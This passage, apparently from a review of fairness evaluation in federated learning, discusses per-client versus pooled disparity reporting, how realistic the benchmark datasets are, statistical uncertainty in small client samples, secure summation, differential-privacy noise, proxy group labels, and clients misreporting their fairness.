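Several recent papers go beyond a single average in different ways. Zhang and colleagues report both the pooled gap and the largest gap at any client. Their results for ordinary federated averaging show how much the largest client gap adds to the pooled figure. They divided each dataset among clients in two ways, one varying only the mix of groups from client to client and the other varying the link between group and outcome.

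| Data | Pooled gap: mix varies | Pooled gap: link varies | Largest local gap: mix varies | Largest local gap: link varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.359 | 0.404 |
| Adult | 0.177 | 0.160 | 0.231 | 0.236 |
| Photographs | 0.144 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| Exam records | 0.216 | 0.182 | 0.219 | 0.307 |

On all four datasets, the pooled gap was smaller when the link between group and outcome varied, but the largest local gap was bigger. That arrangement would look slightly fairer to anyone who checked only the pooled gap. On the exam records in that arrangement, FedFB, which corrects the pooled gap, left a pooled gap of 0.067, while one client still had a gap of 0.232.

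These figures come from federations of only two or five clients. Zhang and colleagues kept them small so that each client would have enough records to measure its gap. That is reasonable, but checking the worst of two clients is a weak test of a method meant for dozens of hospitals or banks.

The pFedFair tests described earlier single out the client whose majority group differs from the federation's. This is sensible, because a shared model is likely to suit that client badly. But the client was chosen in advance, and the largest gap could be at another one.

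The main results for FairFedDrift, by contrast, average ten clients and ten periods into one figure per dataset. On the digit images, the ratio between the two groups' accuracies was 0.92. The ratio could have been 0.92 at every client in every period, or 0.93 in 90 of the 100 client-period combinations and 0.83 in the other ten, perhaps those just after the drift. Because the ratio always divides the lower accuracy by the higher, gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. But the average does not show how long a group was served by a poor model, which is much of what readers need to know about a method for handling drift.

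The most detailed results are in *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark that compared six federated methods and reported figures for each demographic group at each client. One task was to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 50% for a model that guesses at random.

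Li and colleagues conclude that their method, FairLoRA, improves both performance and fairness. It gives each demographic group a few parameters of its own within a shared model. PromptFL, the comparison method, trains only a short learned prompt and has no fairness correction. At one of the three sites, the detailed figures are less favourable to FairLoRA.

| Third site, by race | PromptFL | FairLoRA |
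|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| AUC, Asian patients | 72.5% | 81.9% |
| AUC, Black patients | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| AUC, White patients | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 9.7 points | 28.0 points |

FairLoRA improved the average by four points, but only Asian and White patients benefited. The drop for Black patients is about the size of the variation between runs and may be due to chance, but the increase in the equal opportunity gap is several times larger than that variation. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the method would need to see the results for each group as well as the average.

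Li and colleagues prefer another summary, the equity-scaled AUC, because they consider gaps designed for two groups less informative when there are more. It divides the overall AUC by a penalty for differences between groups:

overall AUC / (1 + Σ_g |AUC_g − overall AUC|).

The absolute value means that a group lowers the score by doing better than average as well as by doing worse. This affected PromptFL's results on three-dimensional eye scans:

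| | AUC, non-Hispanic patients | AUC, Hispanic patients | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second site | 76.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Third site | 79.0% | 99.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups had a higher AUC at the third site, yet its equity-scaled score was lower. The lower score makes sense if the aim is equality, but not if the aim is the best attainable result for the worst-served group. Relying on a single score means choosing between these aims without stating the choice. The 99% figure is itself doubtful because Hispanic patients made up only 3.7% of the data, which leaves about 40 of them per site for testing, and not all of those had glaucoma.

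### How closely test data resemble real federations

The data used in an evaluation limit what even a detailed report can reveal. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 121 papers published up to the end of 2024 and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the intended field of use. Most split a standard machine-learning dataset into artificial clients.

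Many papers on group fairness cited finance, justice or healthcare as their motivation but tested on the Adult or COMPAS datasets or on photographs of celebrities. Only one, on predictions about students, used data from a real federated setting for both its motivation and its tests. Of 26 papers on rewarding clients for their contributions, one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

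Taik and colleagues covered every kind of fairness in federated learning, so the 10% figure does not apply to group fairness alone. They also classified the papers by hand and acknowledge that this involved judgement. Salazar and colleagues' narrower survey supports the general picture. About two thirds of its 48 works used the Adult dataset, a quarter used COMPAS, and none used text.

How researchers divide a dataset among clients determines which disparities they can find. *Training Fair Models in Federated Learning without Data Privacy Infringement* (2021) split 40,000 Adult records evenly and at random among 50 clients. Clients in such a split differ only by chance, so their local gaps differ from the pooled gap only by chance. The test can therefore show whether a method works without pooling the data, but not whether it copes with clients that differ, which is the harder problem. Each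 client also has only 800 records, of which about 30 belong to women with high incomes, so even a perfectly fair model would appear to have large equal opportunity gaps at some clients.

Splits that vary only the mix of groups between clients, such as the one in *FairFed*, are more demanding, but federated averaging's gap barely changed in that split as clients became more alike. In *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, where the mix of labels also differed between clients, the gap shrank as the split became more balanced. A claim like "heterogeneity increases unfairness" therefore needs to specify how the clients differed.

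Dividing US census data by state avoids the artificial sorting because states already differ in their populations, in how groups are distributed, and in how features relate to income. But states are still poor stand-ins for banks or hospitals. A bank's records cover the customers it attracted and approved, whereas census records don't depend on a model's decisions. One agency also collected all the census records with one questionnaire, while real institutions may define the same variable differently. And no institution decides whether to hire or lend to someone by predicting whether they earn more than $50,000.

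At the far end are image datasets with an invented protected attribute. For its tests on handwritten digits, *When the Server Steps In* treats odd and even digits as the two groups and gives each client images of a single digit. This choice breaks the usual definitions of fairness:

- Equalized odds has nothing to compare. Every image of a 3 is in the odd group, and there is no even 3.
- A perfect classifier predicts odd digits only for odd images, so it violates demographic parity as badly as possible.
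- Each client has only one group, so no client has a local gap at all.

Any gap measured on these data must be between different digits, for example in accuracy on odd and even ones. Such a test can show whether training remains stable when clients differ extremely, but it provides no evidence about demographic groups. The digits with inverted colours in the FairFedDrift experiments are also artificial, but they are better for comparing groups because a 3 can occur in either colour, so both groups can be tested on the same task.

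*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) still uses older datasets (COMPAS, German credit records and heart disease data). It tests a method for vertical federated learning, in which clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and an online shop might. The paper divides each dataset's columns among three clients. Because all three have data on the same people, their populations do not differ, and results from this setting provide little evidence about differences between local populations.

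### Benchmarks built for federated fairness

Researchers have begun to build datasets in which clients have different fairness problems. *A Benchmark for Client-level Fairness in Federated Learning*, by Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, proposed a preliminary framework for testing fairness globally and at individual clients. *FeDa4Fair* extends this into a library and twelve ready-made datasets, drawn from US census records, a Dutch census and photographs of celebrities.

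In half of the datasets, clients have disparities on different attributes, such as sex at one client and race at another. In the other half, the attribute is the same, but the most affected group differs between clients. Each kind has a version with about 50 clients, similar to a group of institutions, and one with 100 or more smaller clients, similar to a group of devices.

Heilmann and colleagues create the pattern they want by removing some records with a negative outcome from chosen groups or changing the recorded outcome to positive. In the income data, they did this until every client had a gap above 0.09. The altered data are useful for finding out how a method fails, because the researchers know which biases they added, but can't show how often the failure would occur, because they made sure every client was biased. They state that the altered data no longer represent the states they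 came from, and advise using them only to develop and test methods.

*FairFedMed* uses medical records instead. One part contains eye images from 16,681 patients at one Boston hospital, which Li and colleagues divided into three artificial sites with somewhat different mixes of patients. The other part contains 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two real sources, the public collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. These sources differ in their patients and in how the hospitals took the images, and dividing a single dataset cannot reproduce those differences.

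Li and colleagues chose the X-rays so that 40.5% of the images at each site showed disease. This makes accuracy easier to compare between sites, but it means the benchmark does not test how methods handle differences in disease prevalence, which can make one model's demographic parity gap vary between hospitals.

Taik and colleagues name two other resources that reflect real concerns about fairness or federated learning, but consider both limited in scope. Folktables provides the US census tasks, and FLamby is a collection of healthcare datasets for federations of institutions. They also point out that simulations usually treat clients as interchangeable apart from their data, although real clients differ in computing power, legal obligations and how often they take part. They therefore recommend that evaluations report participation and drop-out alongside fairness.

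Neither *FeDa4Fair* nor *FairFedMed* is set up to test change over time. The American income data in *FeDa4Fair* all come from 2018, and although the eye patients in *FairFedMed* visited between 2010 and 2022, Li and colleagues divided them by site, not date. Census data would allow tests of both differences between clients and change over time. Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on these data for fifty states over five years, or 250 combinations of state and year. Researchers could train federated methods on the same records and report each group's error rates for every state and year. Although five years is a short period and the clients would still be states, this would test the methods on real changes instead of artificial drift.

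## How reliably can disparities be measured with small, private client datasets?

A client with a few dozen people in each group can detect only large disparities. Suppose a bank tests a model on 40 repayers from each of two groups, and the model's long-run true positive rate is 80% for both. Each measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points. The gap combines the errors of both rates, so its standard error is

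√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.089.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 18 points, in each direction. With so few people, a real gap of 15 points can't be reliably distinguished from no gap.

Halving this margin takes four times as many people, while every finer breakdown leaves fewer. Suppose group b makes up 10%, 20% and 40% of borrowers at the large, middle and small banks, and each bank keeps a fifth of its loans for testing. If 80% of group a and 50% of group b repay, and the model approves 80% of repayers everywhere, the margins are:

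| Comparison | Repayers tested | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Groups a and b, all three banks | 14,176 and 1,140 | ±2.4 points |
| Groups a and b, small bank | 192 and 80 | ±10 points |
| Women and men in group b, small bank | 40 and 40 | ±18 points |
| Women and men in group b, small bank, one quarter of the year | 10 and 10 | ±35 points |

Even a national database can be too small for some comparisons. In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, the true positive rate of the model predicting deaths was 8.6 points higher for women than for men, but the 95% interval ran from −22.5 to +21.5 points. The test data included about 2,600 operations on women, probably fewer than 30 of whom died. The interval for the accuracy gap was narrower, from 11.2 to 13.7 points, because accuracy is calculated from all patients and the true positive rate only from those who died.

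### Why the worst client looks bad even when none is

Chance affects the largest gap across clients more than it affects any single client's gap. Suppose the model treats both groups alike at every client, and each client tests it on 40 repayers per group. The table gives the median of the largest measured gap, using a normal approximation.

| Number of clients | Median largest gap | Chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero |
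|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 5% |
| 3 | 11 points | 14% |
| 10 | 16 points | 40% |
| 50 | 22 points | 92% |

An auditor who looked only at the worst of 50 clients would usually find a gap above 20 points even in a perfectly fair system. Averaging the absolute gaps across clients would still give about 7 points, because chance gaps in either direction count as positive.

When clients' datasets differ in size, the largest measured gap tends to come from one of the smallest datasets, because gaps measured on small datasets vary most. Ranking clients by measured gap may therefore mostly rank them by dataset size.

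### Separating real gaps from chance

The simplest remedy is to publish a confidence interval with every measured gap. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), ignoring estimation error causes both false alarms and missed harms. But the usual formula for standard error fails in very small groups. If a model approves all ten people in a group who repaid their loans, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true approval rate of 74% would approve all ten about one time in 20. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the data, fails in the same way because every resample also contains ten approvals. Exact methods for small counts avoid this problem.

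A federation can also set a minimum cell size. With a true positive rate of 80%, measuring the gap between two groups with a margin of error of 10 points requires about 123 repayers in each group. But a minimum excludes the smallest groups from the audit, and they may be the worst served. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because other racial groups were too small. Their 2013 data included 1,171 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients. At the overall death rate, that is about 13 deaths to split between training and testing. An audit should list such groups as "too few to measure" and try to combine data from several periods or clients, although this can hide gaps in opposite directions.

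Partial pooling keeps the small clients but moves their estimates towards the average:

adjusted gap = w · (client's gap) + (1 − w) · (average gap), with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the real gaps across clients, and SE is the standard error of the client's own gap. The federation can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured gaps. Suppose the average gap is 4 points, τ is 5 points, and a small client with a standard error of 9 points measures a gap of 22 points. Its weight w is 0.24, so its adjusted gap is about 8 points. A large client with the same measured gap but a standard error of 2 points would have an adjusted gap of about 19.5 points.

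The adjusted figures are more accurate on average, but they can understate a severe disparity at one small client. Publishing them beside the original gaps and intervals lets readers see how much the adjustment changed each gap.

Testing many gaps also requires stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 clients and an overall rate of 5%, each test gets a rate of 0.1%, so a gap must exceed 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. This makes real gaps harder to detect. If one client with 40 repayers per group approves 80% of the repayers in one group and 60% in the other, an uncorrected test detects the gap about half the time and a corrected one about one time in ten.

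A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clients. Another option is to flag clients using a lenient threshold and then retest them on new records. The second test will usually clear clients whose gaps were due to chance and flag the others again.

### How a server can add counts it cannot see

The server needs only total counts to calculate a global gap, and secure summation lets it get them without seeing any client's figures. Suppose North, East and West approve 60, 80 and 70 repayers from group b. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999. One bank in the pair adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. All sums wrap around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

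| Bank | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| North | 60 + 517 + 903 | 480 |
| East | 80 − 517 + 248 | 811 |
| West | 70 − 248 − 903 | 919 |

The three numbers add up to 2,210, which wraps around to 210, the correct total. Each secret number is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Each number sent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so the server learns nothing from any one of them alone. Real systems use much larger numbers and need a backup procedure for clients that drop out before the secrets cancel.

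The banks repeat this for the other counts. If the totals are 210 approvals among 300 repayers in each group, the server can calculate that the global equal opportunity gap is zero. But because secure summation reveals only the totals, the server can't determine the size or direction of each bank's gap. The banks could have no gaps or, as in the earlier example, opposite gaps that cancel out.

A federation can recover some of this information by summing more quantities. Each bank could contribute a 1 if its gap favours group a by more than 10 points and a 0 otherwise, then do the same for group b in a separate total. From totals of 1 and 1, the server would learn that two banks have opposite gaps, but not which banks. This secrecy is weaker in small federations because, with only two banks, either can subtract its own counts from a published total and learn the other's.

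### What privacy noise costs

Even a correct total can reveal private information about someone, for example if it changes by one when a known person joins the data. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to published figures. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 0.05 it is 1.05, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a count, the standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε people, which is 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 28 people at ε = 0.05.

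The noise added to each count has the same scale at every client, so it distorts small clients' rates most. At the bank with 40 repayers per group, the model approves 32 in each. Adding noise at ε = 1 to all four counts widens the margin of error on the gap from 18 to about 22 percentage points. At ε = 0.05, the noise is about as large as the counts, and the measured gap is useless.

Duan and colleagues used the census dataset Adult with two clients to test how such noise affects their linear program, which adjusts decisions after training to limit local and global gaps. The program needs each client's own figures, so secure totals across clients are not enough.

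| Privacy level | Local disparity | Global disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| ε = 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |
| Federated averaging, no correction | 0.287 | 0.215 | 84.8% |

At the strongest privacy level, local disparity was four times as high as without noise but still about a quarter of what federated averaging produced. The small differences are uncertain, since the same noiseless method had a local disparity of 0.039 in the main experiment. These figures measure the disparity left after a correction based on noisy statistics, not how accurately an auditor could measure disparity. They are also averages over the two clients, so they don't show whether the smaller client, which received more noise relative to its size, did worse.

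Clients can measure a global gap with less noise by combining secure aggregation with differential privacy. Each client adds only a fraction of the noise needed for privacy, so the secure total contains the full amount once instead of once per client. This does not reduce the noise needed for local gaps.

### Missing and wrong group labels

Many clients don't know which groups the people in their data belong to. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to legal limits on collecting such information and to people's reluctance to disclose it. A common substitute is a proxy, such as a group label inferred from a name or postcode. A proxy that matches the real groups poorly can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

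Random errors in group labels make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose a model approves 80% of the applicants in group a who would repay and 60% of those in group b, the two groups have equal numbers of such applicants, and a fifth of the group labels in each are wrong. The measured rates are then 76% and 64%, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points. If 10% of the labels are wrong at one bank and 30% at another, the same 20-point gap appears as 16 points at the first and 8 at the second, so the first bank seems less fair even though the real gaps are equal.

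Proxy errors that are related to the model's decisions can make the gap look larger. Suppose the model approves 80% of group a's repayers. Half of group b's repayers live in one district, where the model approves 40% of them, and it approves 80% of the rest, so group b's real rate is 60%. If the proxy assigns only people from that district to group b, the measured gap is 40 points instead of 20.

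If a bank knows the error rate e of its group labels and the errors are random, it can correct the measured gap by dividing it by 1 − 2e. The margin of error must be divided by 1 − 2e too, so if a fifth of the labels are wrong, a margin of 18 percentage points grows to about 30. Training methods that protect groups without specifying them don't need group labels, but they can't measure the gap between two particular groups.

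### When clients misreport their fairness

Clients may have an incentive to understate their disparities. In *OursFed*, Xin, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse a server that gives more influence and larger rewards to clients with smaller demographic parity gaps. They prove that if the server relies on clients' own reports and divides each reward among those who report the same gap, clients do best by reporting the smallest possible gap, whatever their real one.

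The proposed remedy is a menu of contracts. Each contract specifies a fairness level, how many records the client must use in training, and a reward. The client's payoff is its fairness times the reward, minus the cost of using its data. Suppose each record costs one unit, and the server asks clients with fairness 0.9 for 900 records and clients with fairness 0.6 for 300. The optimal reward formula then gives 1,167 units for the first group and 500 for the second.

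| Client's real fairness | Payoff if it claims 0.9 | Payoff if it claims 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.6 | −200 | 0 |

The less fair client would lose by exaggerating its fairness, and the fairer one would gain nothing by understating it. But these payoffs assume the reward is multiplied by the client's real fairness, which the server can't see. If the server used the reported figure, the less fair client would receive 0.9 × 1,167 − 900 = 150 units for exaggerating and nothing for telling the truth, so the contract still needs an independent check of clients' fairness.

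Xin and colleagues illustrated the contract by calculating its terms for 100 simulated types of client. They used real data to test the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On COMPAS, their method had a measured disparity of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for federated averaging and 0.21 for FairBatch, another fairness method. On Adult, the figures were 0.12, 0.17 and 0.13.

OursFed also smooths approval rates across neighbouring values of a continuous attribute, such as age, so that a few records with accidental errors have less influence. On synthetic data with such records added, the smoothed estimate was closer than the unsmoothed one to the gap in the uncorrupted data. However, smoothing could also understate a real disparity that affects only a narrow range of ages.

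In *GuardFed* (2025), the server tests the group fairness of each client's update on its own small, clean dataset. These tests are subject to sampling error because the dataset is small, and they are impossible if secure summation hides the individual updates. Rance and Svoboda (2025) found in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* that training methods designed to resist hostile clients often produce unfair models. One plausible reason is that an honest client with an unusual population can look like an attacker.

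### Certifying the worst gap in nearby populations

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but assumes that future applicants come from the same population. The Wasserstein audit by Ehyaei and colleagues also allows for changes in applicants' features, and certifies that no allowed change would push the gap above a chosen limit. In the simplest version, each person's features can change by up to a distance δ.

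Suppose the small bank's model approves 32 of 40 repayers from group a and 30 of 40 from group b, a gap of 5 points. Two refused repayers from group a are within δ of approval, and three approved repayers from group b are within δ of refusal. In the worst nearby population, the model approves 34 repayers from group a and 27 from group b, and the gap is 17.5 points. The auditor repeats the calculation for gaps in group b's favour and reports the larger result.

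Another version limits the average movement instead, so some people can move further if others stay still. The algorithm calculates each person's distance from the approval boundary, then moves the people whose changed decisions would widen the gap most for the distance moved, until it reaches the limit.

The radius δ has to cover both sampling error and future change. For sampling error, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if N is large enough and δ exceeds α/√N, the worst gap calculated from N records is, with high probability, at least as large as the real gap in the population the records came from. The constant α depends on the family of models and the required confidence. The auditor must judge how much future change to allow for. To cover populations up to δ away from the real one, Ehyaei and colleagues recommend a radius of δ + α/√N. However, the inequality they prove for this larger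 radius limits how pessimistic the certificate can be, and does not establish that the certificate covers all those populations.

The experiments used 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01. With these values, the theorem applies only if α is below 0.32. The formula for α makes it at least 96 times a measure of how varied the family of models is, so α is probably much larger than 0.32. The radius is better understood as a practical choice than as one derived from the theorem.

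A bank could base the allowance for future change on how much the features of borrowers who repaid changed in past years. This allowance depends on how the bank scales the features, because the distance measure must equate, for example, a $1,000 change in income with some number of years in work. The certificate also assumes that every group label and recorded outcome is correct, so it offers no protection against a poor proxy or a dishonest client.

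Ehyaei and colleagues did not test their audit in a federation, but the simplest version would be easy to adapt. It needs only counts of how many people in each group fall on either side of the approval boundary and how many of them are within δ of the boundary. The banks could add these counts securely, without revealing their own, and certify the global gap. Certifying each bank's local gap would require a separate audit at that bank, with far fewer people in each group.
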